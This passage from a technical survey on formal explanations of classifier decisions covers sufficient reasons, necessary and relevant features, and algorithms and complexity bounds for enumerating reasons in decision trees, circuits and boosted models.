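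Huang and colleagues prove only that testing relevance for neural networks is no harder than the second level. But a network can compute any "or" of "and"s with one hidden unit for each "and", so testing relevance is at least as hard for networks as for those rules. For ordered binary decision diagrams, which test features in the same order on every path, how hard it is to test relevance was still an open question in 2025.

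Decision trees are the exception because a program can read all their contrastive explanations from the leaves. It then discards any explanation that contains a smaller one, and the relevant features are those that appear in the remaining explanations. Audemard and colleagues and *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) proved that this takes polynomial time. Capdevielle and Cifuentes extend the result to trees with numerical features. They also believe that Audemard and colleagues' time bound is too low, and that the time grows with the number of features times the square of the tree's size.

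Huang and colleagues' proof of hardness for monotonic classifiers starts from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For the formula "(x or y) and (not x or not y)", the classifier has one feature for each of "x", "not x", "y" and "not y", plus an extra feature t. It assigns class 1 if both features for the same variable are on, or if t is on and each bracket has at least one feature on. The instance has all five features on.

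Two of the reasons are {x, not x} and {y, not y}. A reason that contains t can't contain either pair, since t would then be superfluous. It therefore contains at most one value for each variable and still satisfies both brackets, which makes it a solution of the formula. The two such reasons here are {t, x, not y} and {t, y, not x}. If the formula had no solution, t would be irrelevant. A fast test for relevance would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

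In practice, Huang and colleagues let a logic solver propose candidate sets for a monotonic classifier:

1. The solver proposes a set that contains the feature in question.
2. The program runs the classifier with all the free features at their lowest values, and again with them at their highest. If the classes differ, the set isn't sufficient, and later candidates must include at least one of the features it left out.
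3. If the classes agree, the program also frees the feature in question and repeats the two runs. If the classes now differ, the feature is relevant.
4. If they still agree, the set didn't need the feature. Later candidates must leave out at least one of the set's other features.

The feature is irrelevant if the solver runs out of candidates. On neural networks designed to be monotonic, trained on five small datasets, a query about one feature took between 1.4 and 8.3 seconds on average. For d-DNNF circuits with 183 to 513 features, a different method that calls a solver once averaged less than 25 seconds on every dataset. One query took almost 16 minutes. Between 85 and 100 per cent of the queried features in these circuits were relevant, so a full list of relevant features could be very long.

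In *ExplAIner*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) developed a language for asking such questions about models with on/off features. Necessity and relevance can each be written in it as a fixed query. If sufficiency is quick to check, as it is for decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a program can answer either query with a fixed number of calls to a logic solver, though each call can take exponential time in the worst case.

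### One spare copy is enough

Capdevielle and Cifuentes call their test for necessity "bittersweet", because a condition that is so easy to check is also very demanding. A single spare copy of the evidence is enough to make a feature unnecessary. The ten-group classifier shows this when each group has the same number of lit pixels:

| Lit pixels in each group | Sufficient reasons | Necessary pixels | Relevant pixels |
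|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 59,049 | 0 | 30 |

With one lit pixel in each of the ten groups, switching off any lit pixel changes the class, so all ten are necessary. If a group has a second lit pixel, neither is necessary, because either one can keep the group lit without the other. Adding a second lit pixel to every group therefore makes the class 1 decision more robust but leaves no necessary features.

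The two sets are therefore of little use for the all-lit image. No pixel is necessary and all thirty are relevant, but the same is true for many quite different rules. For example, with thirty features on, "at least 1 of 30" has 30 reasons, "at least 2 of 30" has 435, and "at least 15 of 30" has 155,117,520.

Looking only at necessary features can also hide bias. In the college's decision to admit Bob, neither of the protected features (his sex and his rich hometown) is necessary, so testing them one at a time would miss the bias. A list of relevant features would include both. By Darwiche and Hirth's theorem about classifiers, the classifier is biased if any protected feature is on that list.

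### When the necessary features are enough

The necessary features form a sufficient set if and only if the decision has exactly one sufficient reason. If there is only one reason, the necessary features are the features in that reason, which is sufficient. Conversely, suppose the set N of necessary features is sufficient. Then N contains some sufficient reason R. Every reason contains N, so every reason contains R. Since no reason can contain another, R is the only one.

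A program can quickly test whether a decision has more than one reason. It finds the necessary features, then runs the checker once to see whether they are sufficient together. If they are, they form the only reason. If not, there are at least two reasons, and a report that lists only the necessary features leaves out part of what guarantees the decision.

The relevant features always form a sufficient set because they include every reason. When there is more than one reason, this set contains superfluous features.

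### How large the two sets are in trained trees

Audemard and colleagues computed both sets for the same decision trees whose reasons they counted. The table gives the median number of features per decision. Each feature is one of the tree's yes/no tests.

| Dataset | In one sufficient reason | Necessary | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| compas | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| contraceptive | 11 | 8 | 25 |
| recidivism | 14 | 6 | 60 |
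| spambase | 15 | 9 | 68 |
| farm-ads | 20 | 16 | 73 |
| mnist49 | 22 | 9 | 91 |
| christine | 12 | 8 | 92 |
| mnist38 | 19 | 8 | 93.5 |
| bank | 13 | 4 | 200 |
| lending loan | 16 | 8 | 226 |
| bank marketing | 14 | 3 | 247 |
| adult | 16 | 7 | 263 |

Trained trees have less redundancy than the all-lit image, and a typical decision has at least a few necessary features. On adult, the medians are 7 necessary features and 263 relevant ones. The necessary features make up less than half of a typical reason, while the full list of relevant features is about sixteen times as long as one reason.

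These numbers help explain why mnist49 decisions typically have many more reasons than farm-ads decisions. Going by the medians, 16 of the 20 features in a farm-ads reason are necessary, so only about four can differ between reasons. In an mnist49 reason, about 13 of the 22 can differ.

The size of the gap between the two sets is a poor guide to the number of reasons, although a gap is required for there to be many, and Audemard and colleagues say it explains why the number can be enormous. The gap between the medians is 84 for christine and 82 for mnist49, but the median number of reasons is about 63,000 for christine and over seven million for mnist49.

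One digit image in the paper has 19,115,685 reasons, with 6 necessary features and 94 relevant ones. Its reasons can differ only in the 88 relevant features that aren't necessary. If we knew only how many features were necessary and relevant, we could tell only that the image had at least two reasons and, by Sperner's theorem, at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵.

### What irrelevance does establish

An irrelevant feature appears in no sufficient reason. If the relevant features stay fixed, all the irrelevant ones can vary at once without changing the class. The guarantee for unnecessary features is much weaker. In the all-lit image, any one of the thirty unnecessary pixels can go dark without changing the class, but darkening all thirty changes it.

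This guarantee can rule out most of the tests a model uses. The adult trees used 2,975 tests on average, and more than 2,700 of them are irrelevant to a typical decision.

An irrelevant feature's value can still affect the explanation. In the example from Huang and colleagues, feature 2 is on and irrelevant, and feature 1 is necessary because switching it on would change the class. But that switch would change the class only because feature 2 is on. If feature 2 were off, the reasons would be {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,4}, and feature 1 would no longer be necessary. A feature can be irrelevant because its actual value favours the other class and so can't help guarantee the predicted one.

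A feature that is irrelevant to one decision can still affect the classifier's other decisions. If a lender grants loans to all men and to anyone with a high income, sex is irrelevant to the decision for a woman with a high income but not for a woman with a low one.

### Facets

A *facet* is a feature that is relevant but not necessary, so it appears in at least one reason but not in all of them. A decision therefore has facets exactly when it has more than one reason. The digit image with 19,115,685 reasons has 88 facets.

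Facets come from answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which a problem can have many solutions. Users explore them by requiring or forbidding one facet at a time, without listing or counting the solutions. The same approach works for the all-lit image. Requiring one pixel leaves 19,683 of the 59,049 reasons, none of which contains the other two pixels in its group. Forbidding that pixel instead leaves 39,366. Once the user requires one pixel from each group, only one reason remains.

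Forbidding features is computationally much easier than requiring them. To find out whether any reason avoids a given set of features, a program removes them all and uses the checker to test whether the rest are sufficient. Requiring several features is harder because two features can each be relevant without appearing in the same reason, like features 1 and 2 of the orchid. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that deciding whether some reason contains every feature in a given set is NP-hard, even for decision trees. The problem takes polynomial time if the number of required features is fixed, but each extra feature multiplies their time bound by the size of the tree.

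In *Complexity of Faceted Explanations in Propositional Abduction*, Schmidt, Maizia and colleagues (2025) study facets in a more general setting. They start from logical rules, some hypotheses and an observation to explain. In their example, a sailor sees that the usual Wednesday race isn't taking place. Under the rules, there is no race on a Wednesday if the weather is calm or there is a storm. The two minimal explanations are "Wednesday and calm" and "Wednesday and storm", so "Wednesday" is necessary, and "calm" and "storm" are facets.

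The difficulty of recognising a facet is now known for all but two types of rules. It is often not much harder than deciding whether any explanation exists. For some types of rules, however, deciding whether one exists takes polynomial time, while recognising a facet is NP-hard. The same classification applies to relevance, which settles most of a question that had been open since 2003.

These results don't apply directly to classifiers, where a sufficient reason always exists. For a classifier, recognising a facet means testing that a feature is relevant and that it isn't necessary. The second test usually takes little computation, so nearly all the difficulty is in the first.

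Schmidt and colleagues also asked whether there are two explanations that differ in at least a given number of hypotheses. Deciding this is NP-hard even when every rule has the form "if x then y", for which recognising facets takes polynomial time. So a program may quickly identify where explanations differ but still struggle to find two that differ a lot.

### Features that the classifier uses somewhere

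Necessity and relevance describe a single decision. Capdevielle and Cifuentes also define usefulness, which is a property of the whole classifier. A feature is *useful* if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input.

They prove that every useful feature is necessary for at least one decision, and that every feature relevant to at least one decision is useful. The first claim follows directly from the test for necessity. The second is Darwiche and Hirth's theorem about biased classifiers, applied to a single protected feature.

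The difference between necessary and relevant features therefore disappears when we look at all decisions together. Every pixel is necessary for some image, even though none is necessary for the all-lit one. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) had already proved that every feature is either necessary for some input or redundant for the whole classifier. It also shows that, although a single decision can have billions of sufficient reasons, only one minimal set of features is sufficient for every input at once. That set consists of the useful features.

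Testing usefulness is closely related to testing whether two models always give the same answer. It takes polynomial time for decision trees and ordered binary decision diagrams, but no polynomial-time method exists for models written as an "or" of "and"s unless P = NP.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes rank features by the number of inputs for which each is necessary. In the ten-group example, a pixel is necessary when the other two in its group are dark and every other group has a lit pixel. This holds for 2 × 7⁹ images, or about 7.5 per cent of the total. For decision trees with on/off features, computing this number takes time proportional to the square of the tree's size.

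They tested the score on trees trained to predict house prices, bicycle rentals and income, and compared it with average SHAP scores. On average, the two rankings shared at least 2.7 of their top three features on each dataset. On the income data, the two methods always ranked a different feature first, capital gains for the new score and a person's family relationship for SHAP. The new score gives every combination of values equal weight, including combinations that never occur in real data, so a high score doesn't show that a feature decides many real cases.

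## Can all the reasons be listed?

A complete list of reasons would show which features belong together in a reason; the necessary and relevant features don't show this. Running the deletion procedure in random orders is a poor way to build the list. On the all-lit image in the ten-group example, finding all 59,049 reasons would take about 683,000 runs on average, and even then the runs wouldn't show that the list was complete. A better method can use the hitting-set relationship between reasons and contrastive explanations to avoid repeats and detect when the list is complete.

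### The enumeration algorithm

Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, use a version of MARCO, an algorithm that originally found conflicts among requirements that can't all hold at once. It keeps a list of reasons and a list of contrastive explanations, both empty at first, and repeats these steps:

1. Propose a candidate, which is a minimal hitting set of the reasons found so far that isn't already on the list of contrastive explanations. If there is none, stop.
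2. Ask the checker whether changing only the candidate's features can change the decision.
3. If it can, record the candidate as a contrastive explanation.
4. If it can't, the remaining features form a sufficient set. Shrink this set to a reason by deletion and record the reason.

A logic solver generates the candidates. Each recorded set adds a condition, so that later candidates share at least one feature with each recorded reason and don't repeat a recorded contrastive explanation.

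A candidate that passes the test has no superfluous features. If a smaller part of it could change the decision, that part would share a feature with every reason, so the candidate wouldn't have been a minimal hitting set. A new reason can't repeat an earlier one, because it contains none of the candidate's features and every earlier reason contains at least one.

If deletion always tries the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the algorithm runs on the orchid tree with the instance (1,1,1,1) as follows.

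| Round | Candidate | Can changing it change the decision? | What the algorithm records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the empty set | no | reason {2,3,4} |
| 2 | {2} | no, (1,0,1,1) is still class 1 | reason {1,4} |
| 3 | {4} | yes, at (1,1,1,0) | contrastive explanation {4} |
| 4 | {1,2} | yes, at (0,0,1,1) | contrastive explanation {1,2} |
| 5 | {1,3} | yes, at (0,1,0,1) | contrastive explanation {1,3} |
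| 6 | none left | | stop |

With no reasons recorded, the empty set is the only minimal hitting set, so the first round is ordinary deletion from all four features. In round 2 the solver could propose {2}, {3} or {4}. It picks {2}, which leaves {1,3,4}. Deletion has to keep feature 1, because {3,4} fails at (0,0,1,1). It can drop feature 3, but then has to keep feature 4. The two reasons have three minimal hitting sets, which rounds 3 to 5 confirm one by one. If the solver had proposed {4} in round 2, the algorithm would have found the same five sets in a different order.

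When the algorithm stops, it has recorded every reason. Suppose it had missed a reason R. No recorded reason lies inside R, so each one has at least one feature outside R. The features outside R therefore contain a minimal hitting set of the recorded reasons. Because R is sufficient, changing the features in that hitting set can't change the decision, so the set would have failed the test in step 2 and produced another reason.

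A user can also stop the algorithm early, after a fixed time or number of reasons. The checker has already proved every recorded set correct, and later rounds never revise one. A partial list proves that the features in its reasons are relevant, but not that any other feature is irrelevant. Its length is only a lower bound on the total number of reasons.

### Aiming at reasons instead

The program can also swap the roles of the two lists. It then works like the search for a shortest reason, except that it accepts any minimal hitting set of the contrastive explanations, not only a smallest one, and carries on after finding a reason. When a proposed set isn't sufficient, the program shrinks the remaining features to a contrastive explanation by fixing one feature at a time. On the orchid tree, the two versions make their discoveries in these orders:

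| Round | Aiming at contrastive explanations | Aiming at reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | reason {2,3,4} | contrastive explanation {4} |
| 2 | reason {1,4} | contrastive explanation {1,3} |
| 3 | contrastive explanation {4} | reason {1,4} |
| 4 | contrastive explanation {1,2} | contrastive explanation {1,2} |
| 5 | contrastive explanation {1,3} | reason {2,3,4} |

Each round yields one new set, and both versions end with both lists complete, so they take the same number of rounds. But the number of calls to the checker varies by round. A set of the kind the program targets takes a single call, while a set of the other kind takes another call for each remaining feature.

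For the all-lit image, a program that aims at reasons finds the ten groups in its first ten rounds. Each later round finds a reason with one call, so the whole list takes at most 59,359 calls. A program that aims at contrastive explanations must shrink a set for each of the 59,049 reasons, which takes between about 650,000 and 1.8 million calls. The decision trees that Audemard and colleagues trained also typically gave far more reasons than contrastive explanations, so a program that aims at reasons should finish sooner there too.

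Aiming at contrastive explanations has a different advantage, in that the early reasons tend to be more varied. The program can record a contrastive explanation only if, for each feature in the explanation, it has already recorded a reason that contains that feature and none of the explanation's other features. Otherwise the explanation wouldn't be minimal. On the all-lit image, the program therefore can't propose a whole group until it has found three reasons that each use a different pixel from that group. A program that aims at reasons doesn't have this requirement, so once it knows the ten groups, it can produce thousands of reasons by changing which pixels it uses from a few groups and keeping the rest the same.

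### Running times on boosted trees

A boosted tree model adds the outputs of many small decision trees and chooses the class from the total. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey give a three-tree example that predicts whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For a separated man with a bachelor's degree who works in sales for up to 40 hours a week, the total is −0.4073, and a negative total means less than $50,000. With only his education and hours fixed, the highest possible total is −0.0010, so those two features are a sufficient reason for the prediction. The only other sufficient reason is his education and marital status.

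Listing all the reasons takes much longer for larger models. In *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) timed three strategies on models with 25 to 40 trees per class, each of depth 3 to 5. They used 75 instances, 15 from each of five datasets: two pairs of handwritten digits (1 or 3, and 1 or 7), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, sarcastic and ordinary headlines, and tweets that did or didn't report a real disaster. They shrank the images from 28 by 28 pixels to 10 by 10 because complete lists were too hard to compute at the original size.

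The first strategy always targets reasons, and the second always targets contrastive explanations. The third starts with contrastive explanations and later switches to reasons, keeping everything it has found. It switches when the last 50 reasons are on average at least twice as large as the last 50 contrastive explanations, or when the newest contrastive explanation is within one feature of the recent average size.

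| Strategy | Average time to finish | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons throughout | 3,255 s (54 minutes) | 2 s | 8.1 hours |
| Contrastive explanations throughout | 19,312 s (5.4 hours) | 9 s | 15.5 hours |
| Switching | 3,510 s (58 minutes) | 9 s | 8.6 hours |

Aiming at reasons was about six times as fast as aiming at contrastive explanations. The type of checker call probably contributed to the gap. The checker must prove that no counterexample exists to drop a feature from a sufficient set, but it only has to find one suitable input to drop a feature from a set that can change the decision, which is usually quicker. Yu and colleagues attribute the slow proofs to the large size of the reasons, but the dropped features are the ones that need these proofs, and a larger reason leaves fewer of them.

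The variety of the early reasons helped only briefly. Yu and colleagues used the partial lists to estimate how often each feature appears in the full list. Aiming at contrastive explanations gave better estimates for about the first 4 per cent of the slowest strategy's running time, and a better ranking of the features for about the first 1 per cent. Aiming at reasons produced more reasons throughout, so this advantage came only from variety. Variety isn't guaranteed, although Yu and colleagues say it is. On the all-lit image, the first two reasons can share nine of their ten pixels.

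The switching strategy gave good early estimates and finished in close to the best time. Even so, an average of nearly an hour is a long time to explain one decision about a 100-pixel image or a short text, and the models were small by 2023 standards.

### What "efficient" can mean

Computer scientists usually call a program efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the input. No program can meet that standard when the output is exponentially long. At a million reasons per second, listing all 482,185,073,664 reasons for the digit image that Audemard and colleagues describe would take five and a half days. For a decision about one person in the adult dataset, which has more than 1.5 × 10²⁵ reasons, it would take over 470 billion years.

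Researchers therefore measure the time against the length of the list. Mary (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Minimal-Transversal Enumeration of Bounded-Dimension Hypergraphs*, defines three standards, each stricter than the one before:

- *Output-polynomial time*: the total time is polynomial in the combined size of the input and the complete list.
- *Incremental-polynomial time*: for every number i, the program produces the first i items in time polynomial in the input size and i.
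- *Polynomial delay*: the wait for each item, and the wait between the last item and the end, is polynomial in the input size alone.

A program that meets only the first standard may print nothing until it has almost finished. Under the second, the first few reasons come quickly, but the waits can grow as the list gets longer. Under the third, the limit on the wait for each new reason stays the same however many have already been printed.

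### Results for different models

| Model | Listing all the reasons for one decision |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial delay |
| Monotonic classifier | not output-polynomial unless P = NP |
| Decision tree | as hard as listing minimal hitting sets |
| Ordered binary decision diagram | at least as hard as listing minimal hitting sets |
| Decision-DNNF circuit | at least as hard as listing minimal hitting sets |

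In a linear classifier, fixing a feature raises the lowest possible score by an amount called its gain, and a set of features is sufficient when its gains add up to at least a threshold T. The program sorts the features by gain, largest first, and tries both including and excluding each one in turn. It continues down a branch only if the gains included so far, plus all those still undecided, add up to at least T.

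As soon as the included gains reach T, the included features form a reason. The total was below T before the program added the last feature. That feature has the smallest gain in the set, so removing any other feature would also bring the total below T. Every choice the program follows leads to at least one reason, so with n features it takes at most about 2n steps to get from one reason to the next.

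For example, suppose four features have gains of 5, 3, 2 and 2, and T is 7. The program finds {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,4}. It then leaves out feature 1 and finds {2,3,4}, whose gains add up to 7. For "at least 10 of 20" with all twenty features on, every gain is 1 and T is 10. The list has 184,756 reasons, but the program takes at most about forty steps to find the next one.

Listing all the reasons is much harder for monotonic classifiers, as Huang and colleagues' construction for relevance also shows. They build a classifier from a logical formula. Each variable paired with its negation is a reason, and any other reason corresponds to a solution of the formula.

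If the formula has no solution, the list contains only these pairs, and an output-polynomial program would have to finish it quickly. We could run the program for that long and see whether it stops with only the pairs. If it doesn't, the formula has a solution, so this test would solve satisfiability in polynomial time. de Colnet and Marquis cite a related 2021 result that deciding whether a decision has a given number of reasons is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers.

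A decision tree's contrastive explanations are quick to list, so listing its reasons amounts to listing the minimal hitting sets of those explanations. De Colnet and Marquis prove the converse, that an output-polynomial method for listing a decision tree's reasons would give one for listing the minimal hitting sets of any collection of sets. They prove the same for ordered binary decision diagrams, and it follows for decision-DNNF circuits, which include those diagrams. Decision-DNNF circuits are d-DNNF circuits in which every "or" is a choice between the two values of one feature.

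It is easier to list all the prime implicants of a decision-DNNF circuit than only those that match one instance. De Colnet and Marquis list all of them in incremental-polynomial time. A simpler, bottom-up method is output-polynomial because no part of the circuit has more prime implicants than the whole. But a part can have more reasons for an instance than the whole circuit does, so a program that listed reasons from the bottom up might build long intermediate lists even when the final list is short.

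### Is listing minimal hitting sets still an open problem?

Michael Fredman and Leonid Khachiyan published the fastest known general method in 1996. It takes a collection of sets and a list of minimal hitting sets, and tests whether the list is complete. If it isn't, a version of the test returns a missing one, so repeating the test produces the whole list. When the collection and the list have combined size N, one test takes at most

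> N^O(log N / log log N)

steps, where O hides a constant factor. This is called quasi-polynomial time, because the exponent grows, but only slowly. Ignoring the constant, the exponent is about 4.6 when N is a million and 7.5 when N is a trillion. Nobody has found a polynomial test, which would give an output-polynomial way to list minimal hitting sets.

In *An ETH-based quasipolynomial lower bound for Dualization* (12 October 2026), Kobayashi, Kurita and Wasa proved that no such test exists if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true. ETH is the hypothesis that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether all the clauses in a list, each with three alternatives, can be satisfied at once.

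The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a collection of sets. It divides the variables into blocks and creates one element for each way of setting a block. Every solution of the formula then gives a minimal hitting set with exactly one element from each block. Other minimal hitting sets may contain two elements from the same block, but extra elements in the collection keep these small. The program can therefore list the small ones in advance, and that list is complete exactly when the formula has no solution.

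Two weeks later, on 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, with a version for the proof checker Lean, and Anthropic then released its own. Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary proof, as Cook reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026). The argument that a polynomial test is impossible therefore rests on a false premise. But as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out, results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true.

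The conversion from 3-SAT doesn't depend on the hypothesis. The collection and list that Kobayashi and colleagues build have total size 2^O(n^(2/3) (log n)^(1/3)), so a polynomial-time test for hitting sets would solve 3-SAT in about that time. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n), which is much slower for large n. Such a test would therefore require a far greater advance on 3-SAT than the one that disproved the hypothesis. Kobayashi and colleagues' impossibility result still holds if we replace the hypothesis with the weaker assumption that no such advance is possible.

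Elbassioni (2026), in *Unconditional Lower Bounds for the Fredman–Khachiyan Algorithms for Monotone Boolean Duality Testing*, proves without any such assumption that Fredman and Khachiyan's two algorithms are not polynomial. For the faster one, the exponent grows on some inputs at least in proportion to √(log N / log log N), the square root of the expression in the upper limit. These results don't rule out a different, polynomial algorithm. Elbassioni, writing after Kobayashi and colleagues' paper appeared, still calls the problem's exact difficulty an outstanding open question. The problem is also absent from the 40 theoretical computer science topics in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results that OpenAI released in early October.

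Incremental-polynomial methods exist when every contrastive explanation has at most k features, for some fixed k, although their running times grow quickly with k. Mary argued that polynomial delay is impossible when k is at least 4, but the argument assumed a hypothesis stronger than ETH. Both hypotheses have since been refuted, so the question is open again.

None of this makes today's explanation software faster. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fredman and Khachiyan's algorithms, by contrast, run much faster in practice than their theoretical limits suggest.

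### Asking for one more reason

A reader who has one reason may want only a second, which is much easier to find than the whole list. The program frees one feature of the known reason and tests whether all the other features are sufficient. If they are, deletion shrinks them to a different reason. If the test fails for every feature of the known reason, no other reason exists. On the orchid tree, freeing feature 1 of {1,4} leaves {2,3,4}, which is the second reason.

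To find a third reason, the program has to leave out at least one feature from each of the first two. If both have ten features, there may be 100 combinations to try. Once it has found ten such reasons, there may be ten billion. The enumeration algorithm uses a solver to propose these combinations, so it doesn't have to try them all.

ExplAIner, the query language from Arenas and colleagues, lets a user state such requests as logical formulas. It represents a set of features as a partial input with blanks for the free features, so {1,4} becomes (1, blank, blank, 1). If x is the instance and y is the known reason, a request for another reason z can take this form:

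> z is sufficient for x, and z does not contain all of y.

The user then asks for a z from which no feature can be dropped without breaking these conditions. Any such z is a reason, because a smaller sufficient set inside it would also not contain all of y and so would meet the same conditions. Choosing the z with the fewest features gives the shortest of the other reasons.

An older language called FOIL can define a reason, but Arenas and colleagues prove that it can't define a shortest one, even for decision trees. Their proof uses trees that assign class 1 when all the features in the first block are on or all the features in the second block are on. When every feature is on, each block is a reason, and the shorter block is the shortest reason. No single FOIL formula can correctly compare the lengths of the blocks in all such trees. ExplAIner adds a direct comparison of the number of features.

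For decision trees and d-DNNF circuits, a program can answer a fixed request for a sufficient reason with a polynomial number of calls to a logic solver. This guarantee doesn't cover listing every reason, because each new request must exclude all the reasons already found, and that makes the request longer each time.

The second reason may differ from the first by only one feature. A user who wants a more distinct alternative can ask for a reason that shares no features with y. To find one, the program frees all of y at once and calls the checker once. This always succeeds for the all-lit image, because each group has two other lit pixels, but always fails for the orchid, because both reasons contain feature 4.

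## Can the whole set be reported without a list?

The 59,049 reasons for the all-lit image in the ten-group example come from combining the same ten choices in every possible way. A report could state the ten choices and leave the combining to the reader. Researchers have proposed reporting a single logical formula, the list of contrastive explanations, or a score for each feature instead. A reader can recover all the reasons from either the formula or the contrastive explanations, but the scores lose a lot of the information.

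### The complete reason

Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as all its sufficient reasons joined by "or". Any equivalent formula will do, so it doesn't have to look like a list. Greg's two reasons for admission become

> exam and (earlier application or work experience).

The complete reason for the orchid is "4 and (1 or (2 and 3))". For the all-lit image it is ten "or"s joined by "and":

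> (1 or 2 or 3) and (4 or 5 or 6) and … and (28 or 29 or 30).

This formula has thirty literals, which are conditions on single features such as "pixel 1 is lit". It replaces a list of 59,049 reasons, each containing ten pixels.

The formula can also replace the checker. A set of features is sufficient exactly when the formula is true with the literals in the set treated as true and all others as false. A feature is necessary if making only its literal false makes the formula false. The decision is biased if the formula is false when the unprotected features are true and the protected ones are false. Bob's formula, "grades and (male or rich hometown)", is false when only his grades are treated as true, so the decision is biased. Each test takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

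Relevance is harder to determine from the formula, because a feature can appear there without being in any reason. In another of Darwiche and Hirth's examples, April is a first-time applicant who passed the exam and has good grades and work experience, but does not come from a rich hometown. The sufficient reasons for the decision on her application are {exam, first application, grades} and {exam, first application, work experience}. The formula their method builds for her still includes her hometown.

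The formula also separates people who got the same decision for different reasons. Darwiche and Ji call two instances *congruent* if the values they share are enough to guarantee the decision. The instances that satisfy a complete reason are exactly those congruent with the original instance. Susan was admitted to the same college as Greg, but she doesn't satisfy his formula because they share only the exam result, which doesn't guarantee admission.

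### Building the formula from a tree or circuit

Darwiche and Ji build the complete reason for a decision tree from the leaves upwards. For yes/no features, the steps are:

1. Replace each leaf of the instance's class with "true" and every other leaf with "false".
2. At each test, take the formula for the branch that the instance follows. Join it by "and" to "the feature keeps its value, or the formula for the other branch holds".

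The second step works because, if the feature is free, an input can take either branch, so both branches have to guarantee the class.

In the three-feature tree with every feature on, the two bottom tests give the formulas "2" and "3". The instance goes to the branch with feature 3, so the top test gives "3 and (1 or 2)", which contains both reasons, {1,3} and {2,3}. Each feature appears once in this formula and in those for the larger complete trees, so 31 literals cover 1,806 reasons and 63 literals cover 3,263,442.

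The method also handles several classes, features with more than two values, and decision graphs, whose branches can merge. It splits a numeric feature's range at the tree's thresholds and treats each interval as one value. A tree for irises that compares petal width with 0.6, 1.5 and 1.7 therefore has one petal-width feature with four values, instead of three yes/no tests.

Treating each column as one feature can leave far fewer reasons to summarise. Darwiche and Ji's tree for the adult dataset gave an average of 2.8 reasons per decision, while some decisions by Audemard and colleagues' trees had more than 10²⁵. The choice of features may explain only part of this difference, because Darwiche and Ji also pruned their tree. It had 726 nodes, while Audemard and colleagues' trees had an average of about 12,900.

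Darwiche and Hirth's earlier method works on decision-DNNF circuits, in which every "or" has the form "(X and A) or (not X and B)". It has two steps:

1. Add a third option, "A and B", to every such "or". This doesn't change which inputs satisfy the circuit, because if A and B both hold, the value of X makes no difference.
2. Replace every literal that is false of the instance with "false".

The first step prevents the second from losing reasons. For example, the rule for the three-feature tree is "(not 1 and 2) or (1 and 3)". Without the option added in the first step, the second step would leave only "1 and 3" and lose the reason {2,3}.

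Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit. But the circuit has to describe the class that the instance received, and there is no efficient general way to turn a decision-DNNF circuit for class 1 into one for class 0.

### When the formula is too long or says too little

A formula that grows in proportion to the tree or circuit can still be very long. One of Darwiche and Ji's decision graphs has 46 features and about 3.7 million nodes. Its decisions had fewer than ten reasons on average, excluding the few decisions for which the program ran out of time. A formula built node by node could have millions of parts, so a plain list of the reasons is the better report here.

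Simplifying the formula helps, but it is an extra step. For the orchid tree, the method produces eleven literals, one for each test, while the shortest equivalent formula has four literals.

A neural network first has to be compiled into a suitable circuit. This has worked for some types of network, but the circuit can be exponentially larger than the network.

Even a short formula may tell the reader little about the particular instance. The complete reason for the all-lit image, for example, is the classifier's entire rule for class 1, so it is as hard to read as that rule. The same is true whenever the instance has every feature on and switching a feature on can only favour the predicted class.

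The length of the complete reason also depends on the form it is written in. For the rule "at least 10 of 20" with all features on, the complete reason can be stated in words as "at least ten of the twenty features are on". It has 184,756 parts when written as an "or" of "and"s and 167,960 as an "and" of "or"s, but a decision graph that goes through the features in order and counts those that are on needs only 110 tests.

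### Contrastive explanations as the report

Each of the ten "or"s in the all-lit formula is a contrastive explanation. Darwiche and Ji prove that joining the features of each contrastive explanation by "or", and then joining the results by "and", always gives the complete reason. The list of contrastive explanations therefore contains the same information as the formula, and a reader can check it one item at a time.

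One pass through the list shows whether a feature is necessary or relevant, whether a set is sufficient, and whether the decision is biased. The decision is biased if at least one contrastive explanation contains only protected features.

For a decision tree, the list can't be longer than the number of leaves with a different class, because every contrastive explanation comes from one of those leaves and each leaf gives at most one. If C is a contrastive explanation, some input gets a different class and differs from the instance only on features in C. The path to that input's leaf therefore conflicts with the instance only on features in C, and changing just the conflicting features takes the instance to that leaf. No smaller part of C can change the decision, so the conflicting features make up all of C.

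The mnist49 trees of Audemard and colleagues have about 270 leaves on average, but the median decision had only 61 contrastive explanations and no decision had more than 106. The explanations had a median size of two tests. Darwiche and Ji had similar results with a tree for all ten digits. Their program listed all the contrastive explanations for every decision it tried, an average of 104 per decision, but ran out of time on 622 of 1,000 decisions when listing the sufficient reasons. Sixty short sets are still a lot for a loan applicant to read, though an auditor's software could process them easily.

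Other models have no such limit. The 10-of-20 rule has too many contrastive explanations to list, and by the proof above, any decision tree for it needs at least 167,960 leaves in class 0. In *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) listed both the reasons and the contrastive explanations for finite automata, which read a word symbol by symbol and accept or reject it. They found fewer reasons than contrastive explanations on average, 50 compared with 255.

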